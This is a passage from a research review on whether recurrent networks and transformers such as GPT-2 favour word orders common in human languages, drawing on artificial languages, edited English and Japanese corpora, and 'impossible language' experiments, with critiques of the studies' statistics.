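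The measure here is accuracy, so a positive correlation means alignment. The correlations were similar on the verb test, at 0.27, 0.28 and 0.23, but varied more on the marker test, at 0.14, 0.03 and 0.21. The recurrent designs are therefore not consistently more aligned than the transformer across the two tests.

### Crossing dependencies and models with stacks

*Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*, a later paper by the same three researchers, compares models of nearly equal size and adds a construction found in Swiss German. An example in English words is "We Hans the house helped paint", which means "We helped Hans paint the house". "Hans" goes with "helped" and "the house" goes with "paint", so lines drawn between the pairs would cross.

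A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. It works well for nested phrases but not for crossing dependencies. After "Hans" and "the house" are stored, "the house" is on top, but the next verb is "helped", whose object is "Hans". If the verbs came in the opposite order, each verb's noun would be on top when it was needed.

The researchers tested each of the three designs without a stack and with each of two kinds of stack. A superposition stack blends the results of adding, removing and keeping items into one stack, according to the weight the model gives each action. A nondeterministic stack keeps track of many possible sequences of actions at once. All nine models had about 200,000 parameters. The researchers chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model and language, and trained each model with five random seeds.

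They used only SOV and VOS languages, because linguists have found crossing dependencies only in languages with those orders. Combining the two orders with four other switches gave 32 languages. The training set had 70,000 sentences of 3 to 8 words, including simple crossing dependencies. The longest test sentences had 20 words. The table shows alignment as a rank correlation, so the numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

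| Model | Short | 9–10 words | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | +0.57 | −0.66 | −0.57 |
| with superposition stack | −0.24 | −0.58 | −0.43 |
| with nondeterministic stack | +0.36 | −0.40 | −0.24 |
| LSTM | +0.43 | −0.56 | −0.69 |
| with superposition stack | +0.54 | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| with nondeterministic stack | +0.59 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Transformer | +0.02 | −0.58 | +0.12 |
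| with superposition stack | +0.01 | −0.44 | +0.04 |
| with nondeterministic stack | −0.21 | −0.36 | +0.27 |

The large positive correlations on short sentences come from very small differences in perplexity between languages. The simple recurrent network had an average perplexity of 33.40 on these sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across the 32 languages. At 9 to 10 words, the three designs without stacks had similar alignment, but on the long sentences both recurrent designs favoured common word orders and the transformer did not.

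The transformer had the lowest average perplexity on long sentences, at 289, compared with 314 for the LSTM and 346 for the simple recurrent network. But it was misaligned on all four tests that combine crossing dependencies with relative clauses, with correlations from +0.35 to +0.58, while both recurrent designs had negative correlations on all four. The models were about the same size, so size cannot explain this difference.

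The researchers again favor limited memory as the explanation, but suggest that unstable training may also be responsible. Models with the same design and training data sometimes had very different perplexities depending on the random seed, and this noise could obscure a preference. Noise could plausibly explain the results with nondeterministic stacks. With one, the LSTM lost its alignment, and its perplexity on long sentences had a standard deviation across seeds of 36% of the mean, compared with 18% without a stack. Noise explains the difference between the designs without stacks much less well. The simple recurrent network varied by 44% and was still aligned, while the transformer varied by only 21%.

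Small changes within a design also had large effects. The recurrent network with a superposition stack has a shortcut connection from the stack to its final layer. Removing the shortcut changed the network's alignment at 9 to 10 words from −0.58 to +0.04. A transformer with one superposition stack layer had an alignment of −0.42 on long sentences, but one with two had +0.04. Whether a model is a recurrent network or a transformer therefore does not determine its alignment.

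### Likeness to human languages and likeness between models

Typological alignment measures how closely a model's preferences match the frequencies of human word orders, not whether two models agree with each other. In the 2025 study, the simple recurrent network and the LSTM had alignments of −0.43 and −0.33 on the longest sentences. Given those values, the correlation between the two models' perplexities could be anywhere from −0.71 to +0.99. Two models with zero alignment could also have identical preferences.

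The table below compares the models directly on the same languages. It shows El-Naggar and colleagues' average perplexities for the longest sentences, with each order's rank from easiest to hardest in brackets.

| Order | Share of human languages | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOV | 54% | 91.8 (1) | 131.9 (1) | 102.3 (4) |
| SVO | 23% | 93.2 (2) | 160.7 (3) | 97.9 (1.5) |
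| OSV | 4% | 94.6 (3) | 141.5 (2) | 99.4 (3) |
| VSO | 12% | 109.0 (4) | 180.9 (4) | 107.6 (6) |
| VOS | 5% | 114.2 (5) | 207.5 (6) | 97.9 (1.5) |
| OVS | 1% | 118.0 (6) | 205.5 (5) | 104.0 (5) |

The rank correlations here were calculated for this report and do not appear in the study. The simple recurrent network and the LSTM differ by one rank on four of the six orders and agree on the other two, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is therefore 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or about 0.89. Of the 720 possible arrangements, 12 match at least this closely, so unrelated rankings would do so 1.7% of the time. The transformer's rank correlation is 0.23 with the simple recurrent network and −0.06 with the LSTM.

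Much of the match arises because both recurrent networks did better on the three orders with the subject before the verb than on the three with the subject after it. Any two rankings that share this division have a correlation of at least 0.54.

Size is unlikely to explain the match, since the LSTM has about 72 times as many parameters as the simple recurrent network. The languages' different entropy floors could make any two models' rankings similar, but they should also have affected the transformer's ranking. A difference in training settings is harder to rule out. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training to discourage memorization, was 0.1 for both recurrent networks and 0.3 for the transformer.

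Another possibility is that the transformer has no strong preference, rather than a different one. Its perplexity was only 10% higher on its hardest order than on its easiest, compared with 29% for the simple recurrent network and 57% for the LSTM, so small random differences could change its ranking of the orders.

### Changing the order of the training sentences

If architecture determined these preferences, reordering the training sentences should not change them. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) tested this in *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, using the same 96 languages and model settings. They trained the models in six stages, from three-word to eight-word sentences, instead of mixing the lengths. Each stage also included a few sentences of every earlier length so the models would not forget them.

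Alignment usually became weaker. At 9 to 10 words, the simple recurrent network's alignment went from −0.17 to +0.21. On the longest sentences, it went from −0.43 to −0.20, while the LSTM's and the transformer's changed by only about 0.01.

El-Naggar and colleagues also correlated the models' perplexities across all 96 languages. The correlation between an architecture trained on mixed lengths and the same architecture trained in stages was generally lower than the correlation between two random seeds. It was only 0.04 for the LSTM on short sentences, 0.15 for the simple recurrent network on sentences of 9 to 10 words, and 0.28 for the transformer on the longest sentences. The order of the training sentences can therefore change which languages a model predicts well, even when the architecture and grammar stay the same.

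The two recurrent designs still had similar results on the longest sentences when the models were trained in stages. When the six basic orders are ranked by perplexity, the correlation between the simple recurrent network and the LSTM is 0.94 (also the author's own calculation). The transformer's correlation is −0.09 with the simple recurrent network and 0.20 with the LSTM. Both recurrent networks again did best on the three orders with the subject before the verb. The languages and test sentences were the same as before, so this is not independent confirmation, but it makes it less likely that the match was an accident of one training procedure.

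## Rewriting real text to break common word-order patterns

The artificial languages described so far have small vocabularies and no subject matter. Their sentences contain no idioms, lists of dates or typing errors, and a verb like "eat" is as likely to take "wall" as "pasta" for its object. A preference that appears in such a language might disappear in ordinary text, which gives a model many more clues.

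An experimenter can instead create a counterfactual language by rewriting real text with a rule that changes one grammatical property. The rewritten text keeps the topics and vocabulary of the original but, like any real text, has no known entropy floor. The rule also leaves the rest of the source language unchanged, which was White and Cotterell's objection to Ravfogel and colleagues' altered English. A program usually has to parse each sentence before rearranging it, and it makes mistakes. An artificial language avoids this problem because the grammar that produces a sentence also supplies its structure.

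*Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses ten counterfactual languages, five made by editing English text and five by editing Japanese text. Each edit reverses the word order in one kind of phrase, which breaks a pattern that most human languages follow.

### Word-order harmony

Along with its verb-object order, English has prepositions, as in "from Tokyo". Japanese, with its object-verb order, has postpositions, so the same phrase is "Tōkyō kara", or "Tokyo from". Linguists use the word "adposition" for both. The linguist Joseph Greenberg described many such correlations in 1963 after surveying 30 languages, and Dryer, in *Relationship between the Order of Object and Verb*, a chapter of an online atlas of languages, gives counts for this one:

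| | Postpositions | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|
| Object before verb | 472 | 14 |
| Verb before object | 42 | 456 |

About 97% of the languages that put the object before the verb have postpositions, and about 92% of those that put the verb before the object have prepositions. Languages that follow such correlations are called harmonic. Dryer found no correlation, however, between verb-object order and adjective-noun order. Linguists disagree about how general the correlations are. *The evidence for word order correlations* (Dryer, 2011) replies to a study that found no evidence for some of them and considered others specific to particular language families.

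A bias in learners could explain harmony. Xu and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which adults and children learned small artificial languages and favoured harmonic orders. Speakers of rare non-harmonic languages also favoured these orders.

History could also explain it, because adpositions often develop from nouns and keep their position. A language with the order "the inside of the house" tends to develop a preposition, as in "inside the house", while one with the order "the house's inside" tends to develop a postposition. Dryer found that 31 of 35 verb-first languages with postpositions put the possessor first, which fits this account. But those languages may simply have kept their postpositions after changing from object-first to verb-first order. Tigre, a language of Eritrea, changed in the opposite direction and kept its prepositions.

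### Editing one kind of phrase at a time

Xu and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia and ran them through Stanza, a program that produces dependency parses. A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "is running from July to August", for example, "July" and "August" depend on "running", "from" depends on "July", and "to" depends on "August". To put objects before verbs, the editing program works as follows:

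1. It finds the words that depend on a verb through certain labels. Xu and colleagues define objects loosely, so "July" and "August" count.
2. It collects each of these words together with everything that depends on it, which gives "from July" and "to August".
3. It moves these phrases to the other side of the verb in mirror order, so the nearest phrase stays nearest. The result is "to August from July is running".
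4. It repeats this for any other verbs in the sentence.

The other four edits use the same method on different links. The table shows what each does to one of Xu and colleagues' sentences.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| None | the fact is that the season of strawberries is running from July to August |
| Verb and object | the fact is that the season of strawberries to August from July is running |
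| Adposition and noun phrase | the fact is that the season strawberries of is running July from August to |
| Copula and predicate | the fact that the season of strawberries is running from July to August is |
| Auxiliary and verb phrase | the fact is that the season of strawberries running from July to August is |
| Noun and genitive | the fact is that the of strawberries season is running from July to August |

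A copula is a verb such as "is" in "the fact is that", and an auxiliary is a helping verb such as "is" in "is running". The verb-object edit also moves copulas in the actual corpus, but Xu and colleagues left the copula in place here to make the example readable. Their example of the last edit also moves the second "is" to the end, apparently by mistake.

Testing both English and Japanese helps distinguish a preference for harmony from a preference for heads that come first. Models with either preference should do worse on English with postpositions. On Japanese with prepositions, models that prefer harmony should also do worse, while models that prefer heads first should do better.

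### How accurate the edits are

To check the program, three of the researchers marked the swaps it should have made in 280 sentences per language. They also rated the edited sentences from 1 to 5, where 5 means perfect. The percentages below are the share of the program's swaps that matched theirs.

| Edit | English swaps correct | English rating | Japanese swaps correct | Japanese rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
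| Copula and predicate | 59.1% | 4.4 | 55.0% | 4.8 |
| Auxiliary and verb phrase | 95.8% | 5.0 | 72.7% | 4.5 |
| Noun and genitive | 80.0% | 4.8 | 81.0% | 4.8 |
| Verb and object | 74.4% | 4.3 | 85.9% | 4.2 |
| Adposition and noun phrase | 78.9% | 4.7 | 85.8% | 4.6 |

Many of the errors are small. For example, in "he was active in the rsp student wing", the program moved "was" only past "active", while the annotator would have put it at the end of the sentence. Other errors come from the parsing scheme, which gives "we sing and dance in the park" and "we dance and play tag" the same structure. The program treats the two verbs as a unit in both, so the second sentence becomes "we tag dance and play", as if "tag" were also the object of "dance".

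### Slower learning and worse final learning

Xu and colleagues trained two kinds of model on each corpus of 100 million words. GPT-2 small, an autoregressive model, predicts each word from the words before it. LTG-BERT, a masked model, fills in hidden words using the words on both sides. They trained each model for 12 passes through its corpus and repeated the training with three random seeds. They compared these models with baselines trained on the text in its original word order, also with punctuation and capital letters removed.

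A model may need more training to learn an edited language, or it may never learn it as well. Xu and colleagues tested the second possibility most directly in a 2025 version of the paper, where they compared perplexities after the last training pass. Of the ten edited languages, only English with objects before verbs was significantly harder than its baseline (p = 0.03).

This is weak evidence that the other nine were equally easy. Each comparison had only six pairs of networks, one for each combination of model type and seed. A two-sided test of this type on six pairs can't give a p-value below 2/64, or about 0.03, and it reaches that value only if all six differences go the same way. An edited language that was harder in five of the six pairs would not have counted as significantly harder. In the 2026 version, GPT-2 ended with higher perplexity on the edited languages than on the baselines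 for both English and Japanese. LTG-BERT ended slightly higher on edited English and about level on edited Japanese.

The other tests combine the scores from all 12 passes:

| Test | Edited languages significantly worse than baseline |
|---|---|
| Perplexity after the last pass (2025 version) | 1 of 10 |
| Perplexity over all passes | 6 of 10 |
| Choosing the right word order, over all passes | 10 of 10 |
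| General grammar, over all passes | 6 of 10 |

The six languages with worse perplexity over all passes were the five made from English and the Japanese one with objects after verbs. In the 2025 version, none of the Japanese languages had shown a significant difference. Xu and colleagues describe these differences as not very substantial.

In the word-order test, each model was given a sentence in its original and edited orders and had to assign the higher probability to the order used in its training corpus. All the models did much better than chance, so they learned the edited orders, but the baseline models were more accurate overall. In eight of the ten comparisons, the p-value was below 10⁻¹².

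The grammar test checked whether an unusual word order also makes other rules harder to learn. It used sentence pairs such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", edited to match each language. The differences were mostly close to zero, and only four of the six significant results remained significant after Xu and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The English version contained just 335 pairs, five for each of 67 types of error.

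The p-values make these results look more certain than they are. The 72 scores for each perplexity and word-order comparison come from the same six pairs of networks, measured 12 times each, and a network's scores after the seventh and eighth passes are not independent.

Combining the passes also mixes up the two kinds of difficulty, because a model that learns slowly but catches up can have the same average as one that learns quickly but stops improving too early. Xu and colleagues conclude that models learn the implausible languages more slowly, but some of their results suggest the opposite. On the word-order test, models often seemed to level off sooner on the edited languages. Early in training, perplexity was also lower on edited Japanese than on the baseline, perhaps because the edits created simple patterns that models could learn quickly.

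### What the two kinds of model can show

GPT-2 and LTG-BERT are both transformers, so comparing them tests the effect of the training objective more than that of architecture. When Xu and colleagues repeated the perplexity tests separately for each model, GPT-2 did significantly worse on all five edited versions of English and LTG-BERT on four. Neither did significantly worse on any edited version of Japanese. The differences looked larger and more consistent for GPT-2.

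The training objective could explain why. In "from July", GPT-2 can use "from" to predict "July", but in "July from" it has to predict "July" without that clue. LTG-BERT can use "from" to fill in "July" in either order, so word order affects its clues less. But the two models also divide text into different fragments, and LTG-BERT includes several refinements to the basic transformer.

To find out whether the transformer design matters, someone would have to train recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, on the same corpora. If those networks had the same difficulties, the cause would more likely be the languages, the editing or something that many learners share.

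The results also don't show whether GPT-2 and LTG-BERT make the same mistakes, because Xu and colleagues report each model's accuracy but not which sentences it got right. Even if the two did fail on the same sentences, architecture might not be the reason, since both learned from the same edited text. If the parser often misplaces a certain kind of phrase, both models could learn that error.

### Learning bias or editing errors

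Xu and colleagues argue that transformers have no built-in bias specific to language, since the same design works well on images and protein sequences. If transformers still learn harmonic languages more easily, a preference for harmony doesn't require a language-specific bias, and the patterns in human languages may come from more general biases. They acknowledge that this would not show what causes harmony in humans. They also consider the objection that decades of trial and error on language tasks may have built a language-specific bias into the design, but find no explicit sign of one. Evidence on whether GPT-2 prefers human-like languages is mixed. Ziv et al. (2026), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found that GPT-2 doesn't systematically separate natural languages from impossible ones.

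The argument also depends on the edited languages being harder because they lack harmony. In this experiment, every harmonic language is natural text, and an editing program produced every non-harmonic one. Xu and colleagues accept that editing errors could explain some or all of the difference.

Editing errors make a text's rules more complicated, but they don't make the text more random, because a fixed program always produces the same output for the same sentence. To predict the edited text perfectly, a model would have to learn both the new word order and the patterns in the parser's errors. The word-order test puts the edited languages at a particular disadvantage, because models trained on them are scored against whatever the program produced, rather than against sentences that a person wrote, as the baseline models are.

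As a control for text preparation, Xu and colleagues also trained models on the original Wikipedia sentences, with punctuation and capitals. These models had only slightly lower perplexities than the baselines, which shows that removing punctuation and capitals did little harm. The control doesn't test the effect of the swaps.

Errors do not seem to be the whole explanation. The English auxiliary edit was almost perfect, with 95.8% of swaps correct and an average rating of 5.0, yet the models still had higher perplexity on it over the course of training. The Japanese edits had many errors, but four of the five did not significantly raise perplexity. If errors alone made a language harder, the Japanese edits should have raised perplexity more than the English auxiliary edit did.

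An accurate edit can still make a language harder for a reason other than harmony. In the strawberry sentence, the auxiliary edit moves "is" from three to eight words after "season", so a model has to retain the information that the subject is singular for longer. The Japanese version only moves the auxiliary to just before the verb, which barely changes any distances, and it did not significantly raise perplexity. Distance might therefore explain the result as well as harmony does.

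The verb-object edit is also inconclusive. It tended to produce the highest perplexities, which disharmony could explain. The edit leaves English with objects before verbs but keeps prepositions, auxiliaries before verbs and genitives after nouns, so it breaks three of the correlations at once, while each of the other edits breaks one. But editing errors could also explain the result, because the edit requires many complicated swaps and had the lowest average rating in both languages.

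The difference in perplexities between English and Japanese could also arise if models were biased both toward putting heads first and toward harmony. The two biases would add up in edited English and partly cancel out in edited Japanese. However, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that transformers tended to do better on artificial languages with heads last.

Two further edits could help separate these explanations. The first would reverse all five kinds of phrase in English at once, producing a harmonic language with heads last. This language should be easier for models than English with only one reversal if harmony matters most, and harder if editing errors matter most. The second would move English adjectives after their nouns. This requires a parser but breaks no correlation, so any increase in perplexity would have to come from something other than a loss of harmony. Xu and colleagues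 did not train models on either kind of edited text, and they leave better controls for noise to future work.

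## Training models on languages thought impossible for humans

Xu and colleagues' edited languages are unusual, but people could presumably learn them, since Dryer counts 14 human languages that put objects before verbs and still have prepositions. Some linguists argue that there are other languages no child could learn, even with unlimited exposure. Researchers have built such languages by altering ordinary text, and have trained models on them to see whether they are harder for the models to learn than the original.

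These experiments were first designed to test a claim about the human mind. Like most of the earlier experiments, they measure how easily models learn a language. They are relevant to agreement between models because they are an extreme test of whether models favour some patterns over others.

### The claim that language models can learn anything

In March 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky published an essay about ChatGPT in the New York Times with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. They argued that people are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn. Programs like ChatGPT have no such limit, they wrote, and "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Quanta Magazine (2025) explains this as a complaint that language models learn too well to be relevant to linguistics. Also in 2023, Andrea Moro, Matteo Greco and Stefano Cappa argued that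 the distinction can't even be formulated for a language model.

If they are right, transformers have no bias that matches the boundary between possible and impossible languages. Transformers could still share other biases.

Linguists do not agree on where the boundary between possible and impossible languages lies. Moro and colleagues count rules based on the linear order of words as impossible. One such rule would place "not" after the third word of every sentence. Researchers cannot test this directly on children because exposing a child only to an impossible language would be deeply unethical, as Kallini and Potts (2025) write in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*.

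### An early test on recurrent networks

*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) found that those making these claims had cited only one experiment. In that experiment, reported in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, Mitchell and Bowers (2020) trained LSTMs on text with unnatural structures, such as partly reversed sentences and randomly shuffled vocabularies. The networks still learned to match verbs to singular and plural subjects with high accuracy. Much the same weights handled the natural and unnatural structures, which Mitchell and Bowers took as a sign that the networks' knowledge is not human-like.

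A network can reach high accuracy on both kinds of text even if one is harder to learn. It might need far more training on the harder one, and matching verbs to subjects is only a small part of learning a language. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, on a similar task, LSTMs were several points less accurate with some word orders than with others. ChatGPT is a transformer, so a result from LSTMs may not apply to it.

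### Twelve altered versions of English

Kallini and colleagues tested transformers and measured their progress throughout training. They created 12 impossible languages by applying rules that alter English text, and three controls that are English or close to it. GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, it splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf". The table shows what each rule does to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf."

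| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NoShuffle (control) | Leave the tokens alone | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| NondeterministicShuffle | Put each sentence in a new random order | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| DeterministicShuffle | Use one fixed random order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| LocalShuffle | Reorder each group of 3, 5 or 10 tokens in a fixed way | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
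| EvenOddShuffle | Put every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| NoReverse (control) | Insert a marker, R, at a random place | He cleans his very messy books R he lf . |
| PartialReverse | Insert R and reverse the tokens after it | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| FullReverse | Insert R and reverse all the tokens | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
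| NoHop (control) | Replace the verb's ending with a marker, S, right after the verb | He clean S his very messy books he lf . |
| TokenHop | Put S four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| WordHop | Put S four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

DeterministicShuffle has three versions, each with its own set of orders, and LocalShuffle has three, one for each group size. In the hop languages, verbs with plural subjects have a different marker, P.

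The text came from BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words meant to approximate what an English-speaking child hears. Kallini and colleagues trained 75 GPT-2 small models from random weights, using five random seeds for each of the 15 languages. Each model went through its text 10 to 12 times. They then measured each model's perplexity on 10,000 new sentences altered by the same rule as its training text.

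After about 500 of the 3,000 training steps, the models' perplexities had clearly separated. NondeterministicShuffle had the highest, followed by the three versions of DeterministicShuffle and then the three of LocalShuffle, where smaller groups gave lower perplexity. EvenOddShuffle and LocalShuffle with groups of three came closest to English, which had the lowest perplexity throughout. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the hop languages differed only minimally from one another. The ranking did not change when Kallini and colleagues varied how gradually the learning rate rose at the start of training.

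"Mission: Impossible Language Models" concludes that GPT-2 struggles to learn impossible languages, contrary to Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well. However, the largest difference came from the language least suited to testing that claim.

### Why random shuffling is a poor test of bias

Suppose a language has only one sentence, "the old dog chased cats". A model that has learned it gives every word a probability of 1, so its perplexity is 1. Shuffling the five words at random each time produces 5! = 120 equally likely orders. The best possible model then gives the first word a probability of 1/5, the second 1/4, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/2 and the last 1. The product of these probabilities is 1/120.

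The shuffling adds log₂(120), or about 6.9 bits, to the sentence's entropy. That is 1.38 bits per word, which raises the lowest perplexity possible for any learner, whatever its architecture, from 1 to 2^1.38, or about 2.6.

Shuffling a sentence of *n* different words adds at most log₂(*n*!) bits. It adds less if the language already allowed some of the other orders, and nothing if all orders were equally common. The maximum grows with sentence length. For the nine tokens of the bookshelf sentence, it is 18.5 bits, enough to multiply the lowest possible perplexity by about 4.1.

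Even a learner with no bias would therefore have a higher perplexity on randomly shuffled English than on English. To find out whether GPT-2 has additional trouble with shuffled English, Kallini and colleagues would have to subtract the increase in the lowest achievable perplexity from the increase they measured, and nobody knows that minimum exactly for real English.

The other 11 languages largely avoid this problem, because their rules are invertible and leave the entropy floor unchanged. The random position of the marker R raises the floor, but by the same amount in NoReverse. Differences between these languages and their controls therefore reflect how hard they are for GPT-2 to learn.

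These results don't necessarily reflect a preference for human languages, though. In DeterministicShuffle, sentences of each length have their own arbitrary order, so a model must learn 29 unrelated orders just for sentences of 2 to 30 tokens. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that on any theory, several random languages are harder to learn than one. A preference for short rules could produce the same results.

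### Measuring the counting rules directly

The hop languages are a better test, because the rule is simple and linguists have claimed that humans can't acquire rules like it. But perplexity is a poor measure for them, because it averages over all tokens. If one token in 20 is a marker and its surprisal rises by one bit, average surprisal rises by 0.05 bits and perplexity by only about 3.5%.

Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the surprisal of the markers themselves. In one test, they compared how much probability the models gave to the marker in its correct place. In the other, they removed the marker and compared the probability of the next word with that of the missing marker. After "He clean", for example, a NoHop model should give "his" a much lower probability than S. On both tests the NoHop models did best throughout training, followed by TokenHop and then WordHop, though the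 TokenHop and WordHop models did also learn their counting rules.

Counting tokens was also easier for GPT-2 than counting words. People are unlikely to divide "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", so this difference is probably not human-like. It may come from how GPT-2 divides text into tokens, which is separate from the transformer design.

In a third test, Kallini and colleagues examined how the models choose between S and P. They ran a model on the beginning of a sentence with a singular subject, and again with a plural one. They then copied the output of one layer at one position from the plural run into the singular run. If the model now gave P a higher probability than S, that layer and position must have carried the information about number.

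In all three languages, the information was at the subject until about the third of GPT-2's 12 layers and then moved to the last token before the marker. The NoHop models reached nearly 100% on this test after about 1,500 training steps, sooner than the others. The results are averages over five models with different starting weights, which suggests that separately trained transformers can develop similar mechanisms. But the five models for each language learned from the same text, and Kallini and colleagues tested no LSTMs, which might have used a similar mechanism.

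### Counting compared with phrase structure

Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, objects that the hop languages test the wrong contrast, because they compare counting rules with rules about adjacent words. Linguists claim that when related words are apart, human languages identify them by phrase structure and never by counting.

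English questions are the standard example. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?", which a learner could describe as moving the third word to the front. That rule turns "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?". Moving the first "will" fails on "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", where the second must move. Moving the last "will" fails on "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark". The correct rule moves the "will" that belongs to the main clause, and finding it requires knowing how the words group into phrases.

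NoHop puts the marker right after the verb, and WordHop puts it four words later. Their phrase-based rules are identical, including those for forming questions and matching verbs to subjects, but WordHop has an extra rule. GPT-2's difficulty with WordHop could come from counting words or from the distance between the verb and its marker.

Hunter proposes comparing WordHop with a language in which the marker comes after the verb's object:

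| WordHop | Marker after the object |
|---|---|
| She paint the old wooden fence S | She paint the old wooden fence S |
| She paint the fence in spring S | She paint the fence S in spring |
| She paint it with a small S brush | She paint it S with a small brush |
| She paint the fence that is S broken | She paint the fence that is broken S |

Now both languages separate the marker from the verb, and only the rule for placing it differs. Hunter also suggests keeping NoHop and comparing it with a language that puts the marker four words after the subject, as in "He always clean his messy S bookshelf".

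The first comparison requires some contested decisions, because linguists disagree about what counts as the object in phrases like "look up the number". Distance could also affect the result. In the right-hand column, the marker is between one and five words from the verb, and in a corpus full of short objects like "it", the marker would usually be closer to the verb than in WordHop. An experimenter would have to match the distances before attributing a difference to phrase structure. The second comparison is also flawed, because the marker in NoHop always follows a verb, which makes it easier to predict.

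Kallini and Potts discuss Hunter's pairs as candidates for future experiments and ask what kind of model would capture the difference within each pair. The hop results show that GPT-2 learns adjacent markers more easily than distant ones. No one has yet trained models on Hunter's pairs, so it is still unclear whether GPT-2 also learns rules based on phrases more easily than rules based on counting.

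### Testing languages other than English

A preference for English over altered English might be due to something particular to English. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages from four families and on impossible versions of them, using parallel corpora, which contain the same content in each language. GPT-2 could largely distinguish each natural language from its own impossible versions, but some impossible languages were no harder for it than some natural ones.

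Yang and colleagues also tested word orders that no known language uses but that aren't obviously impossible. English puts a demonstrative, a number and an adjective before the noun, as in "these three black cats". According to Greenberg's Universal 20, these three words always appear in this order when they all come before the noun, and in the same order or the reverse when they all follow it. The four words have 24 possible orders, some of which have never been found in any language.

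GPT-2's perplexities did not distinguish the word orders found in human languages from the others, but its performance on a test of generalization did. Similarly, El-Naggar and colleagues' recurrent networks showed a preference for common word orders mainly on sentences longer than those in training.

Ziv et al. reached a more negative conclusion with nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each language and on six altered versions of each. None of the alterations was a random shuffle, so the increase in the entropy floor does not affect their results. Two alterations were new. One swapped each pair of neighbouring tokens, and the other swapped only the first and third tokens of the sentence.

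Ziv et al. compared the average perplexity over the course of training for each of the 54 pairs of natural and altered languages. The natural language was easier in 28 pairs, almost exactly half (p = 0.892). The results varied widely by alteration:

| Alteration | Natural language easier |
|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring tokens | 8 of 9 |
| Reverse the whole sentence | 2 of 9 |
| Swap the first and third tokens | 2 of 9 |
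| The other three combined | 16 of 27 |

The overall figure gives a pair with a tiny difference as much weight as one with a large difference. Swapping the first and third tokens leaves 23 words of a 25-word sentence in place, so any learner should have nearly the same perplexity on both versions. Full reversal is also a weak example of an impossible language, because it keeps phrases together. "The dog in the corner" becomes "corner the in dog the", which is still one unit. Ziv et al. acknowledge that reversal doesn't directly conflict with phrase structure, but argue that it breaks other universal patterns, such as those governing what a pronoun can refer to.

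Without these two alterations, the natural language was easier in 24 of 36 pairs. Excluding them after seeing the results favours finding a difference, yet the same test still gives only p = 0.07. The full result, 28 of 54, is not strong evidence that GPT-2 has no preference. Even if the pairs were independent, it would be compatible with GPT-2 favouring the natural language anywhere from about 39% to 65% of the time. Ziv et al. report about 81 hours of computing, at roughly an hour per experiment, for nine natural languages, each with six altered versions and three controls. This suggests that they ran each corpus only once and so could not tell small differences from random variation between runs.

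Ziv et al. also compared all nine natural languages with all the altered ones. If GPT-2 separated possible languages from impossible ones, altering a language should change its perplexity more than replacing it with another natural language, but they found the opposite. Russian, Italian and all their altered versions had higher perplexity than every version of the other languages. However, the nine corpora differ in the lowest perplexity any model could reach, and each language had a vocabulary of 50,257 words, which covers a different share of the text in each. These factors could explain the large differences between languages, which don't rule out a smaller preference for natural word order.

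Ziv et al. contradict Kallini and colleagues even on English, finding that fully reversed English was easier for the model than its control. Both groups trained GPT-2, so the transformer design can't explain why their results differ. Ziv et al. used different text, split it at spaces instead of into GPT-2's usual fragments, and omitted the gradual rise in the learning rate. They accept that such choices could reverse the differences, but argue that a measure of what languages humans could learn should not be so fragile. For agreement between models, this fragility matters more than whether the bias is human-like, because two transformers from different developers may not share a preference that minor settings can reverse.

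### What would count as a human-like bias

Bowers and Mitchell, who ran the 2020 experiment on LSTMs, think language models failed in the later studies. In a commentary on an article by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, they argue that models learn several impossible languages almost as easily as English. They count only the random and deterministic shuffles as clearly harder, and neither result surprises them. They also cite a 2024 study by Luo, Ramscar and Love, in which models did equally well on forward and backward scientific text. In their view, models that easily learn even one impossible language lack a human learner's biases, and their difficulty with other impossible languages proves little.

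They support the second point with the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that a learning method that does well on some data must do badly on other data. Every learner therefore does badly on some languages. The theorems don't predict which ones, so it would still be informative if they were the languages humans can't learn.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that all of Kallini and colleagues' impossible languages were harder to learn than English, not just two. The rankings support this, but Bowers and Mitchell are right that some of the differences were small. The two sides mainly disagree about what a bias has to do. Futrell and Mahowald say that a model's biases may be soft, making some languages slower to learn without ruling any out, and that these biases can come from general preferences useful for many tasks.

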